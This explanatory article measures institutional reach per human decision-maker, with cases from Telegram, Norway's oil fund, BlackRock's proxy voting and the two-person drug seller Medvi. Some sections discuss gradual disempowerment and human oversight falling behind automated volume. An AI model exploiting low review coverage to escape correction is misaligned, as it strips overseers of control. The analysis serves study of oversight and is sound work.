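# Institutional reach per human decision-maker: what revenue, assets, caseload and automated activity per person say about human control

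## How institutional reach per person is measured

Institutional reach per person is the amount of activity that an institution directs or affects in the outside world, divided by the number of people who work in it or direct it. The figure can vary widely, even between two messaging services of similar size. Telegram has about one billion users (Fortune, 2025) and roughly 50 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024), or around 20 million users per employee. Snapchat had 971 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to *15 Years at Snap Inc* by its chief executive, Evan Spiegel (2026). Its parent company, Snap, had 5,261 full-time employees at the end of 2025 and then announced a cut of about 16% (Fortune, *Snap to cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its global workforce*, 2026). That would leave about 4,400 employees, or around 220,000 Snapchat users per employee.

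Some AI risk researchers watch ratios like these because when an institution needs few people, few people have influence over it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over the work.

The reach ratio is an institution's reach divided by its number of decision-makers. Reach is the amount of outside activity the institution directs or affects, in a stated unit such as dollars, cases or trades. A decision-maker is a person with both the authority and the practical ability to change what the institution does. The ratio depends heavily on which activity and which people one counts. The same kind of ratio rises when a farm buys a combine harvester, which people don't regard as a loss of control, so the terms must be exact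 to distinguish that situation from a loss of control.

### What counts as reach

Six numerators are in common use.

| Numerator | What it measures | Weakness as a measure of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Money from sales over a period | Includes money that goes straight on to suppliers |
| Value added | Revenue minus the cost of goods and services bought from others | Hard to work out from outside, and for public bodies that sell nothing |
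| Assets | What the institution owns or manages on a given date | A large holding may involve very little activity |
| Market value | Share price times the number of shares | Moves with investors' expectations, even if the company does nothing new |
| Caseload | Matters that need a decision in a period, such as claims, applications or court filings | Gives an easy case and a hard one the same weight |
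| Transactions | Completed acts in a period, such as trades, payments or trips | Gives a small act and a large one the same weight |

Revenue per employee is the easiest of these ratios to find for a company. Epoch AI, a research group that has calculated it for AI companies, describes it as a measure of how efficiently a company generates revenue relative to its workforce, and warns that it depends heavily on the sector. Financial firms can earn far more per employee than labour-intensive ones, so a tenfold gap between a bank and a restaurant chain may reflect only the difference in sector.

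Outsourcing also distorts revenue per employee. Suppose a company with $100 million in revenue and 500 employees buys $40 million of goods and services from others. Its revenue per employee is $200,000 and its value added per employee is $120,000. If it then pays a contractor $20 million a year to run customer service and drops 200 people from its payroll, revenue per employee rises by two thirds, to about $333,000, though much the same people may be answering the calls. Value added per employee rises by only about a ninth, to about $133,000, because the contractor's fee is subtracted from revenue. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses value added in its productivity database.

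Assets and market value are stocks, measured on a given date. The other measures are flows over a period, so a ratio of cases per official means little without the period, such as a week or a year.

Raw caseload per judge doesn't account for how long different cases take. Kleiman, Lee and Ostrom, in *Workload Assessment*, describe how US state courts weight each type of case by the time a judge needs for it, since a serious felony takes longer than a misdemeanour. If the number of filings stays flat while the share of felonies grows, judges have more work even though the raw caseload per judge is unchanged.

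### Which people to count

The usual denominator is the number of employees, mainly because companies publish it. This number leaves out contractors and includes many people who cannot change what the institution does. It can also be out of date. Epoch AI found that AI companies' staff numbers were reported later than their revenue, so it assumed that staffing had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months, and it describes the resulting ratios as approximate. The Telegram figure above has the same flaw because it divides a 2025 user count by a 2024 staff count.

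A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. The equivalent for machines is the span of oversight, which is the number of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with limited human input), vehicles or automated actions that one person is responsible for.

Reviewers examine individual actions or cases and can approve, change or stop them. An organisation can easily overcount them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on running AI systems that write software, points out that a workflow may include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or has no authority to stop it. That person does not belong in a count of decision-makers, even with the job title of reviewer.

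Controlling owners, who may be very few, hold enough votes to appoint and remove the people who run the institution. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Pavel Durov*, Telegram's founder puts the core engineering team at about 40 people and agrees that he is the company's only shareholder. So Telegram has 20 million users per employee, 25 million per core engineer and a billion per controlling owner. Because all three figures describe the same company at roughly the same time, a reach ratio is close to useless unless it states both units.

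### Splitting the ratio in two

Let R be reach, L the number of workers and D the number of decision-makers. Then

R/D = (R/L) × (L/D)

R/L is output per worker and L/D is the number of workers per decision-maker. Multiplying them gives R/D, output per decision-maker, for any institution, because L cancels. This separates changes in output per worker from changes in the number of workers per decision-maker, which R/D alone doesn't distinguish.

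A hypothetical insurer settles a million claims a year with 1,000 workers, 50 of whom are managers who can change how the firm settles claims. It buys software that settles routine claims and cuts its workforce to 250. The table shows two versions of what happens next, and a third in which the firm buys no software and only cuts managers.

| | R (claims) | L | D | R/L | L/D | R/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
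| Before automation | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Software, 50 managers | 1,000,000 | 250 | 50 | 4,000 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Software, 10 managers | 1,000,000 | 250 | 10 | 4,000 | 25 | 100,000 |
| No software, 10 managers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

If the firm adopts the software and keeps all 50 managers, output per worker quadruples but the reach ratio stays the same. If it keeps only 10 managers, the ratio rises fivefold to 100,000 claims per manager, with or without the software. With the software, output per worker rises by a factor of 4 and workers per manager by a factor of 1.25, so output per worker accounts for about 86% of the increase, measured in logarithms. Without the software, the whole increase comes from having fewer managers.

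In the automated versions, L counts only people, so the software's work appears as output per worker. With 50 managers and 250 workers, each manager has five workers instead of the previous 20, but also answers for software that settles most of the claims. The lower ratio looks like closer supervision on paper, but neither factor in the identity would change if the managers stopped looking at what the software settled.

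### How much people could check

A separate quantity, review coverage, deals with this. It is the share of automated actions that people could examine properly in the working time they have:

c = (D × H) / (N × t), with a maximum of 1

D is now the number of reviewers, H the hours each has for review in a period, N the number of automated actions in that period, and t the hours needed to review one action properly. The formula includes a maximum because the share cannot exceed 100%, even when reviewers have spare hours.

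Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses the same fraction, without the cap, in an argument about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets people submit more than reviewers can read. When the fraction falls below 1, either some items go unread or each gets less attention than it needs, and reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Naito presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated, but cites research that supports part of it. Patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

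Courts use this arithmetic to work out how many judges a state needs. They set c to 1 and solve for D, which gives D = N × t / H. As Kleiman and colleagues describe the method, a state multiplies the yearly filings of each type by the judge time that type requires, adds up the results and divides by the hours one judge has for cases in a year. More than 25 US states used the method by 2013. California still does, and in August 2026 a committee of the Judicial Council of California (2026) reported that, using updated values for the work year, the work day and the case weights, 18 courts together needed 159 more judgeships.

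The most difficult term to set is t. Courts begin with a time study, in which judges log their hours, but Kleiman and colleagues stress that the time judges spend on a case is not necessarily the time they should spend, so panels of experienced judges adjust the figures. If an institution instead sets t to the time its reviewers currently take, N × t equals the hours they worked, and coverage comes out near 1 however much they rush.

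Suppose a lender has 10 reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year to check loan decisions made by a model. The model decides 30,000 applications a year, and a proper check takes half an hour. Checking every decision would take 15,000 hours, which is what the reviewers have, so coverage is 1 and the reach ratio is 3,000 applications per reviewer. If applications then double and the lender buys a tool that gathers the documents for each file, halving the time a proper check takes, the ratio doubles to 6,000 while coverage stays at 1.

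Now suppose the lender handles the doubled volume with a new model that weighs hundreds of variables, and a reviewer needs two and a half hours to check whether one decision was sound. The ratio is again 6,000. Reviewing every decision properly would take 150,000 hours, but the reviewers still have only 15,000, so coverage falls to 0.1.

Durov said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Telegram removes hundreds of thousands of pieces of content a day. If a person needed one minute to check each removal (a guess, and probably a low one), checking 200,000 would take about 3,300 hours a day. All 50 employees working eight hours on nothing else would supply 400 hours, or 12% of the time needed. Contract moderators, who aren't included in the employee count, would raise that share.

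Coverage tends to fall as automation spreads, because N can grow much faster than D × H. Spiegel told Snap's staff that the time it takes to generate ordinary office writing has dropped to nearly zero, while the time it takes to read it has not changed. More accurate AI does not necessarily help. Naito argues that however rarely the model errs, a reviewer must still work out what kind of statement an output contains and act on the outputs that pass. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed review staff delays overload by only 2.6 years. This reasoning applies best where anyone can submit work for review. A hospital that uses AI to help diagnose its own patients controls its caseload, and Naito accepts that its reviewers may keep pace.

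A company that runs its own AI agents also controls N, at least formally, but whether it will hold N down depends on economic incentives. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a world in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result rises, because experts are scarce and mistakes can take a long time to surface. This creates pressure to deploy unchecked work rather than wait. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly finds that workers who are poor at checking AI output may, when time is short, hand the task over and not check the result at all. Both results are theoretical, but they give a reason to measure coverage again after every increase in volume, even where it started at 1.

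### What a high ratio might indicate

A high reach ratio may reflect higher productivity, where people get more done with the same effort and still direct the result. It may reflect concentration of control, where fewer people direct the institution. Or it may reflect loss of control to machines, where nobody in the institution can reliably direct, correct or stop its automated systems.

Telegram shows the first two together. Durov said that algorithms run its nearly 100,000 servers and that managing them by hand would take thousands of people or more, which is a clear gain in productivity. He also said that Telegram would rather shut down in a country than give its government private messages. He can set that policy for a billion users and no other shareholder can overrule him, so human control of Telegram is concentrated in one person.

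Kulveit and colleagues distinguish concentration of power from loss of human control. They note that much of the debate about AI and the economy concerns power gathering in a small group of people, and ask readers to consider as well that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems at the expense of people generally. They doubt that close oversight would prevent this, because AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for the most extreme version, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People would have to lose both their practical influence over consequential decisions and any realistic means of regaining it, so more automation is not enough to establish it. The paper scores human influence from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that the score does not measure how that influence is shared,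 so a society could score well even if a few people held nearly all of it.

Low review coverage is a warning sign of lost control, but doesn't prove it. People can control a system without judging each of its actions, for instance by setting a preset limit, which is a rule that automatically stops or restricts its activity. A lender whose reviewers can check only a tenth of its loan decisions may still be able to switch the model off within hours and reopen the doubtful files. Full coverage doesn't guarantee control either, because reviewers who check every decision may have no power to reverse any of them.

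## Index funds and Norway's sovereign fund: assets and votes per employee

Investment managers had very high reach ratios before modern AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that invests the state's petroleum wealth abroad, runs the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. At the end of 2025 it had 678 employees and a fund of 21,268 billion kroner, according to its *Key figures* (2026), or 31.4 billion kroner per employee. The fund owned shares in 7,201 companies, and its average holding in the world's listed companies was 1.5%.

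The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) converts that quarter's loss of 278 billion kroner to $31 billion. At that exchange rate, the fund was worth about $2.45 trillion, or $3.6 billion for each of the 678 people.

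BlackRock, an American asset manager, had $14 trillion under management and about 24,900 employees at the end of 2025, or $560 million per employee (BlackRock 2026). The Norwegian figure is more than six times as high, but Norway's manager has one client, the state, while BlackRock needs staff to serve clients in over 100 countries who buy its funds and software.

### Why assets per employee rise and fall

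The table below divides the fund's value on five dates by the same 678 employees, so only the assets change. The 2026 half-year figures come from Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026).

| Date | Fund value (billion kroner) | Value per employee, at 678 staff (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 12,340 | 18.2 |
| End of 2025 | 21,268 | 31.4 |
| End of March 2026 | 19,998 | 29.5 |
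| End of June 2026 | 22,683 | 33.5 |
| End of September 2026 | 22,014 | 32.5 |

The fund's assets at the end of 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, already came to 18 billion kroner for each person on its 2025 staff. Investment returns account for about 61% of the growth in assets over the next four years, new deposits from the Norwegian state for 28%, and a weaker krone for most of the rest.

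A stronger krone can also lower the ratio. EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026) attributes 472 billion of the 670 billion kroner that the fund lost in the third quarter of 2026 to currency effects. These effects lowered assets per employee by about 0.7 billion kroner without changing anyone's control over the fund.

Prices distort money ratios in other sectors too. Suppose a commodity trader with 100 employees buys and resells 100 million barrels of oil a year. If the oil price rises from $60 to $120 a barrel, its revenue per employee doubles from $60 million to $120 million for the same work. If the firm earns a margin of $1 a barrel at both prices and has no outside costs besides the oil, value added per employee stays at $1 million.

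Value added doesn't solve the problem for an oil producer, which owns the oil it sells. When the price doubles, most of the extra revenue counts as value added, though the same crew is running the same wells. Norway's deposits into its fund rose from 80 billion kroner in 2021 to 1,090 billion in 2022, when oil and gas prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An oil field also needs a lot of expensive equipment and relatively few workers, so output per worker is high even at ordinary prices.

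### What the 678 employees decide

Norway's fund needs few people mainly because it holds something close to a benchmark index instead of choosing most of its investments one by one. The Ministry of Finance sets this index, a list of shares and bonds with a weight for each. In 2025, investing this way cost 0.018% of the assets involved, while the outside firms that the fund hires to pick shares, mostly in emerging markets, cost 0.294%, about 16 times as much.

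Those outside firms managed 5% of the money but accounted for 39% of management costs. The count of 678 employees excludes their staff. Leaving out the 1,062 billion kroner they managed lowers assets per employee from 31.4 to 29.8 billion kroner, so outsourcing explains little of this ratio.

The employees also work within preset limits. The fund should aim to keep the expected standard deviation of the gap between its returns and the benchmark's to no more than 1.25 percentage points. At the end of 2025 it was 0.37. The fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company except a property company. These limits govern a slow process, unlike those in automated trading, where large losses can build up in minutes.

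Parliament sets the fund's legal framework and the ministry writes its mandate, so people outside the organisation can change its rules. Until November 2025, the central bank's board could exclude companies from the fund on ethical grounds. The ministry then suspended that power while a committee reviewed the ethical framework, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's account of responsible investment. The 678 employees therefore aren't the only decision-makers, or the most powerful ones. A ratio based on them alone measures how little labour the fund needs, but is almost no help in judging whether Norway controls it.

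### Votes per person at the index funds

Shares usually carry votes on a company's directors, executive pay and mergers. An index fund has to keep a company's shares for as long as the company stays in the index, so it can't easily respond to bad management by selling. It can vote and talk to the company instead, which asset managers call stewardship.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst studied the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They concluded that the managers gave little staff time to most of the companies they held, spoke privately with a small minority of them and tended to vote with management. According to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020), the professors estimated that BlackRock spent fewer than four days of employee time per company on stewardship.

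BlackRock's stewardship team for index funds has grown from 16 people in 2009 to more than 60. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) gives the team's workload for the year to June 2026, and BlackRock (2026) gives separate figures for April to June 2026, when many companies hold their annual meetings.

| | Whole team | Per person, at 60 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, full year | 12,296 | 205 |
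| Shareholder meetings, full year | 16,674 | 278 |
| Proposals, full year | 154,110 | 2,569 |
| Proposals, April to June 2026 | 98,629 | 1,644 |

The true averages are slightly lower because the team has more than 60 members. But the team also includes lawyers, data specialists and communications staff, so the averages are higher for the analysts who decide votes. The team votes on behalf of clients who hold over three quarters of BlackRock's $8.9 trillion in public equities, or roughly $110 billion of shares per team member. That is about 200 times BlackRock's assets per employee.

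If each person works 1,800 hours a year and only prepares votes, the team has about 42 minutes per proposal, or just over one working day per company. From April to June it has about 16 minutes per proposal. In practice it has less, because the same people also held 2,642 meetings with companies during the year.

Whether 16 minutes is too short depends on *t*, the time a proper review takes. If it takes an hour, review coverage is at most 0.7 over the year and 0.27 in the busy quarter. If it takes 15 minutes, the team could just about review every proposal. Nearly half the proposals are director elections or other board matters, many of which are probably quick to judge, but a contested merger could take days. A useful estimate would weight each type of proposal by the time it needs, as US state courts do with their cases.

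### How a small team casts so many votes

BlackRock's team begins with written policies, which include global principles and voting guidelines for ten markets. An outside vendor applies the guidelines to routine, uncontroversial agenda items and recommends votes. It sends other items back to a BlackRock analyst. Analysts can override a recommendation until the deadline and can pass high-profile votes, such as those on mergers, up to regional heads or committees. BlackRock also pays outside specialists to check a sample of votes against its guidelines.

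Voting by guideline works best for questions that a rule can settle. In the year to June 2026, BlackRock's most common reason for withholding support from directors was board independence, which came up at 1,819 companies. A guideline can define an independent director and set how many a board should have, but one that identifies a bad business strategy is much harder to write.

Managers can also buy research and voting recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that study the agendas of shareholder meetings. The two best known are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. BlackRock uses such firms for data and for the mechanics of voting, but follows its own guidelines. In 2025, excluding Japan, BlackRock sided with management on about 77% of the shareholder proposals where ISS recommended voting against management.

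The team meets only selected companies. In the year to June 2026 it met 2,018 companies, about 16% of the number at which it voted, but these made up around 70% of the value of its clients' shares. Norway's fund is similarly selective. In 2025 it voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 meetings, but its portfolio managers, who decide which shares to buy and sell, helped decide the votes at only 613 companies. Those companies accounted for 64% of the value of the fund's shares.

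A small share of companies therefore gets close attention, but those companies account for a fairly large share of the money invested. For a saver who wants to know whether anyone is looking after their investment, the share of money is probably the right measure. It gives little reassurance to a small company whose largest shareholder is an index fund, because a vendor may be applying a guideline to most of the items on its shareholder meeting agenda.

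### Too little stewardship or too much power

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to company management. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of a company's shares, and better stewardship raises their value by 1%, or $10 million. A manager charging a fee of 0.05% a year would earn an extra $5,000 a year, enough to pay for a few days of an analyst's time. Rival funds that hold the same shares would get the same percentage gain without paying for the stewardship.

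Bebchuk also told Harvard Magazine that index fund managers are unlikely to step in when a company performs badly. BlackRock doesn't see intervening as its job. It describes itself as one of many minority shareholders and leaves strategy to a company's board and management. US disclosure rules also encourage restraint, because a large shareholder can use a simpler form of reporting only if it does not try to influence control of the company. BlackRock says it meets this condition.

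The voting record is consistent with both accounts. BlackRock supported management on about 88% of proposals in the year to June 2026, and the Norwegian fund voted with boards on 94% of resolutions in 2025. Critics can read these figures as deference, while BlackRock interprets its own as a sign that most boards act in shareholders' interests. BlackRock also went against management on roughly 18,500 proposals, which is hard to reconcile with simple rubber-stamping, though a vendor applying a rule could have produced many of those votes with little human thought.

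Another worry is that a few people have too much influence. When one set of guidelines governs votes at more than 12,000 companies, the people who write it have more influence over the votes than the analyst who handles any one meeting. At BlackRock, an oversight committee reviews and approves changes to the guidelines every year. A single change can affect many companies. After Norway's fund became stricter about Japanese companies that own large stakes in one another, it voted against board members at 116 of them in 2025.

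This worry is compatible with the complaint about understaffing. A manager can pay too little attention to each company and still have a lot of influence over all of them, because a few people can apply a uniform policy to every company. In this case, a high number of votes per person points to control concentrated in a few people, who exercise it through the guidelines.

BlackRock has responded to concerns about concentration with its Voting Choice programme, which since January 2022 has let eligible clients take part in how BlackRock votes their shares. By June 2026 the programme was open to clients with $3.96 trillion of the $8.79 trillion in BlackRock's index equity funds. Clients with $923 billion had used it, which is 23% of the eligible money and about 10% of the total. The eligible amount had grown by $200 billion in six months, but the share in use had barely changed.

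Voting Choice disperses some control, but less than its name suggests. Institutional clients with separate accounts can write their own guidelines. Other eligible institutions can pick from 16 sets of guidelines written by three proxy advisers, including ISS and Glass Lewis, or from BlackRock's own policies. Switching to an adviser's guidelines takes votes away from BlackRock's team but mostly hands them to another organisation that applies a standard policy to thousands of companies, so it does not by itself give any proposal more human attention.

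### AI tools for voting

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, cut all ties with the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis to rely solely on its own AI tool, Proxy IQ (Fortune, 2026). Days earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to investigate proxy advisers over concerns that political agendas were driving their influence on company votes.

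Banking Dive reported that the change applies to voting at US companies. According to The Daily Upside, portfolio managers use data from the tool, Proxy IQ, to guide their votes. Private Banker International reported that it analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for the managers. By these accounts, people still decide how to vote, and the AI does work that an outside firm used to do.

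Replacing the proxy advisers with software barely changes JPMorgan's ratio of votes per employee, because the advisers' analysts were never in its headcount. Yet fewer people may now examine each proposal. BlackRock voted on an average of 8.5 proposals per meeting in the Americas. If the meetings in JPMorgan's data are similar, they involve more than 25,000 proposals a year. Human control over those votes depends on whether portfolio managers have time to question recommendations and how often they do.

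Norway's fund uses AI at an earlier stage, to flag companies for staff to review. Since 2025, large language models have searched public information about every company on the day it enters the share portfolio, looking for links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. Staff review the findings before making any decision, and in several cases the fund sold its shares before the wider market reacted. The fund can now screen small companies that employees would rarely have had time to research. But staff review only what the models find, so the fund must rely on its quarterly checks and daily news monitoring to catch any fraud the models miss.

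## Companies with very few employees: WhatsApp, Safe Superintelligence, Lovable and Medvi

For startups, the usual counterpart to assets per employee is valuation per employee, the price that investors or a buyer put on the whole company divided by its number of employees. In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees, for about $19 billion, or roughly $345 million per employee. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded the AI research company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In April 2025, when it had about 20 employees, investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, or about $1.6 billion per employee.

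### Valuation and present reach

The two companies look very different if one counts users instead of dollars.

| | WhatsApp, February 2014 | Safe Superintelligence, September 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $19 billion | $5 billion | $32 billion |
| Employees (approximate) | 55 | 10 | 20 |
| Valuation per employee | $345 million | $500 million | $1.6 billion |
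| Monthly users | Over 450 million | None | None |
| Users per employee | Over 8 million | None | None |

When WhatsApp's staff changed the app, they changed how hundreds of millions of people sent messages. Safe Superintelligence had no product, so its staff affected almost nobody outside the company. Yet its valuation per employee more than tripled in seven months because investors had become more optimistic about what it might build.

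WhatsApp's price also mostly reflected expectations about its future. The service charged users little or nothing, and its 2013 revenue was only about $10 million, or less than $200,000 per employee. It looked like an ordinary small business by revenue but a giant by valuation. Users per employee was the closest measure of what its staff could do at the time.

A company's valuation can even change because of events at another company. Facebook paid for WhatsApp largely in its own shares, and a rise in their price before the deal closed in October 2014 took the total to about $22 billion. The increase added roughly $50 million for each of the 55 employees but did not come from any change in WhatsApp's reach.

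The money a startup has raised is a better guide than its valuation to what its staff can do now, because they can spend it. Safe Superintelligence reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025, which was only a sixteenth of its valuation but still $100 million for each of its 20 employees.

### Revenue growth at Lovable

Lovable, a Swedish company, sells an AI tool that builds websites and apps from written descriptions, so its revenue gives some idea of its present reach. In July 2025 it had 45 employees and $100 million in annual recurring revenue. By March 2026 it had 146 employees and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue.

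Revenue had quadrupled, but staff had more than tripled, so revenue per employee rose only from about $2.2 million to $2.7 million. If Lovable had stayed at 45 people, the figure would have been $8.9 million. Lovable added 101 people and $300 million of recurring revenue, or about $3 million per added person, though some of that revenue probably came from work the first 45 had done.

Lovable sells a tool that writes software and presumably uses it, yet it still hired quickly as it grew. A young company can therefore have very high revenue per employee simply because sales have grown faster than it could recruit. A projection from Lovable's 2025 staffing would have greatly underestimated how many people it would need.

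Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income scaled up to a full year. A company that reaches $400 million in March has not yet collected that much, and customers may cancel before it does. Lovable also pays other companies for the AI models behind its product. If half its revenue went to suppliers (an assumption for illustration), value added per employee would be about $1.4 million.

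### Medvi and the one-person billion-dollar company

In early 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted a one-person company worth a billion dollars, which he said "would have been unimaginable without AI". In April 2026 the New York Times presented Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, as a near match. The Star carried the full profile as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026). The Times reporters had access to Medvi's accounts to verify its revenue and profit. Altman told them he seemed to have won a bet with other technology executives about when such a company would appear.

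Matthew Gallagher started Medvi from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. He used the tools to write the company's software and website, make its advertisements and answer its customers. Medvi opened in September 2024, gained 300 customers in its first month and had 250,000 by the end of 2025. Its only other employee is Gallagher's brother Elliot, whose job includes filtering messages so that Matthew can concentrate.

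The profile compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, an older company that also sells prescription drugs online.

| 2025 | Medvi | Hims & Hers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $401 million | $2.4 billion |
| Employees | 2 | 2,442 |
| Sales per employee | $200 million | $983,000 |
| Net profit as a share of sales | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Net profit per employee | $32 million | $54,000 |

On these figures Medvi sold about 200 times as much per employee.

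It is doubtful that Medvi fulfilled Altman's prediction, even setting aside the second employee. The "$1.8 billion" in the headline is Medvi's expected sales for 2026. As Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* points out, the company has no outside investors and nobody has put a value on it. Gallagher said it was taking in more than $3 million a day. At exactly $3 million a day, annual sales would be about $1.1 billion, so reaching $1.8 billion depended on further growth.

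Medvi would have to sell for about 15 times its 2025 profit to be worth a billion dollars. Buyers often pay that much for a fast-growing company, but they would probably want a large discount for Medvi's legal problems.

### The people outside Medvi's payroll

Gallagher outsourced nearly everything that AI could not do. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) adds details to the profile's account of who did the work.

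| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Prescribing | Doctors who work through OpenLoop Health and CareValidate, two companies that run telehealth services for other businesses |
| Preparing and shipping drugs | Pharmacies connected to those platforms |
| Compliance with health rules | OpenLoop and CareValidate |
| Customer service | AI chatbots, Gallagher himself, and later programs from the two platforms |
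| Software | Gallagher with AI tools, and two contract engineers |
| Advertising | Gallagher with AI tools, media agencies, and affiliates, who are outside marketers paid for bringing in customers |
| Law and accounting | Outside firms |

Including just the two contract engineers halves sales per person, from $200 million to $100 million. The larger groups are harder to count because they also worked for other companies. Their labour can instead be estimated by assuming how many hours of outside work each customer needs in a year, including the doctor's assessment, the pharmacy's work, packing and any phone calls. The table below does this for 250,000 customers, with 1,800 hours in a full-time working year.

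| People counted | Number | Medvi's sales per person |
|---|---|---|
| The two brothers | 2 | $200 million |
| Brothers, plus 1 hour of outside labour per customer | 141 | $2.8 million |
| Brothers, plus 3 hours of outside labour per customer | 419 | $960,000 |
| Brothers, plus every clinician in OpenLoop's network | 6,002 | $67,000 |

Medvi's apparent advantage over Hims & Hers disappears at just under three hours per customer. The last row greatly overstates Medvi's outside labour, because it counts all of the more than 6,000 clinicians reported in 2023 by Telecare Aware, a digital health news site, and most of their time must have gone to other companies' patients. But Hims & Hers also sends its prescriptions through a network of doctors, so a strict comparison would count its outside labour too.

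Medvi's spending is a rough check on the three-hour row. The company had sales of $401 million and a profit of $65 million, so it spent about $336 million, mostly on platform fees, marketing and software. To match Hims & Hers' sales per employee, Medvi would need about 400 outside workers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $40 million, or only 12% of what Medvi spent.

Medvi's value added, which excludes what it paid these suppliers, was roughly its profit plus the brothers' pay, or a little over $32 million per employee. That figure reflects how profitable the business was for two people, but it is a poor measure of the labour needed to get a drug to a patient.

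AI probably saved a lot of work. Gallagher's previous company, which sold wristwatches by subscription, hired 60 people and never made a profit. At Medvi, AI tools did work that would once have needed programmers, copywriters, designers and call-centre staff. The claim that two people did the work of 2,442 is much weaker, because most of the medical and physical work still involved people Medvi didn't employ.

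Outsourcing also moves decisions outside the company. According to Medvi's website, OpenLoop's clinicians decide whether to prescribe, so neither brother has the final say on whether a patient gets a drug. Medvi may also be the wrong institution to measure, because a class action complaint by the law firm Chimicles (2025) alleges that it was one of dozens of nearly identical websites with OpenLoop at the hub.

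OpenLoop's reach was wider than Medvi's. In January 2026 an intruder broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients, more than six times Medvi's customer count a few weeks earlier. A reach ratio for Medvi alone leaves out this concentration of patients at a supplier.

### The FDA letter, the false doctors and the lawsuits

On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". Medvi sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and which the FDA does not approve. The FDA said the website medvi.io falsely suggested that Medvi made the drugs and implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. The agency warned that it could seek a seizure or a court order if Medvi did not fix the problems.

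Gallagher replied in April that his company had never received a letter from the FDA. He said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate and had outdated text, that Medvi's own address was medvi.org, and that he had made the affiliate remove the material. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* reports that he also claimed the affiliate had used the company's name without permission.

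The evidence fits this account poorly. Buntz notes that the letter carried Medvi's own email address. In *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, Harrison Dupré found that medvi.org showed the same kind of Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025, when the FDA reviewed medvi.io. A page on medvi.org still showed such bottles in April, after the warning. Medvi did not answer her questions about who the affiliate was or when it took over medvi.io.

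The advertisements caused a bigger scandal. On 3 April 2026 Buntz searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active ads for Medvi, many of them under the names of doctors who apparently did not exist. One was called "Professor Albust Dongledore". Business Insider traced another supposed doctor's profile to an Angolan phone number and a gospel musician. Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates placed "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising, and that the company required them to disclose when doctors were AI-generated or played by actors, or else not to use such portrayals. After Business Insider's reporters contacted him, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

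In his April statement, Gallagher said that Medvi had only recently become aware of advertisements with possibly AI-generated doctors and now prohibited them. But Medvi's website already had a small-print warning that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". Days earlier, Gallagher had compared such images online to stock photographs of doctors that marketers routinely buy.

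Several lawsuits involve Medvi:

- **Unwanted calls or texts.** In May 2025 a plaintiff sued Medvi under the federal law on telephone marketing. Medvi failed to appear in court, and the plaintiff later dropped the case.
- **Weight-loss pills.** The complaint against OpenLoop, filed in November 2025, also targets the pharmacy Triad Rx. It alleges that their tirzepatide tablets had no demonstrated way of working when swallowed. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* reports that the plaintiff bought a month's supply through Medvi for $279.99 and says he never consulted a licensed medical professional. Medvi is not a defendant.
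- **Spam emails.** A class action filed in California on 20 March 2026 accuses Medvi of benefiting from affiliates' spam. It seeks $1,000 per email for at least 100,000 people. One email each would come to $100 million, well above Medvi's entire profit for 2025.

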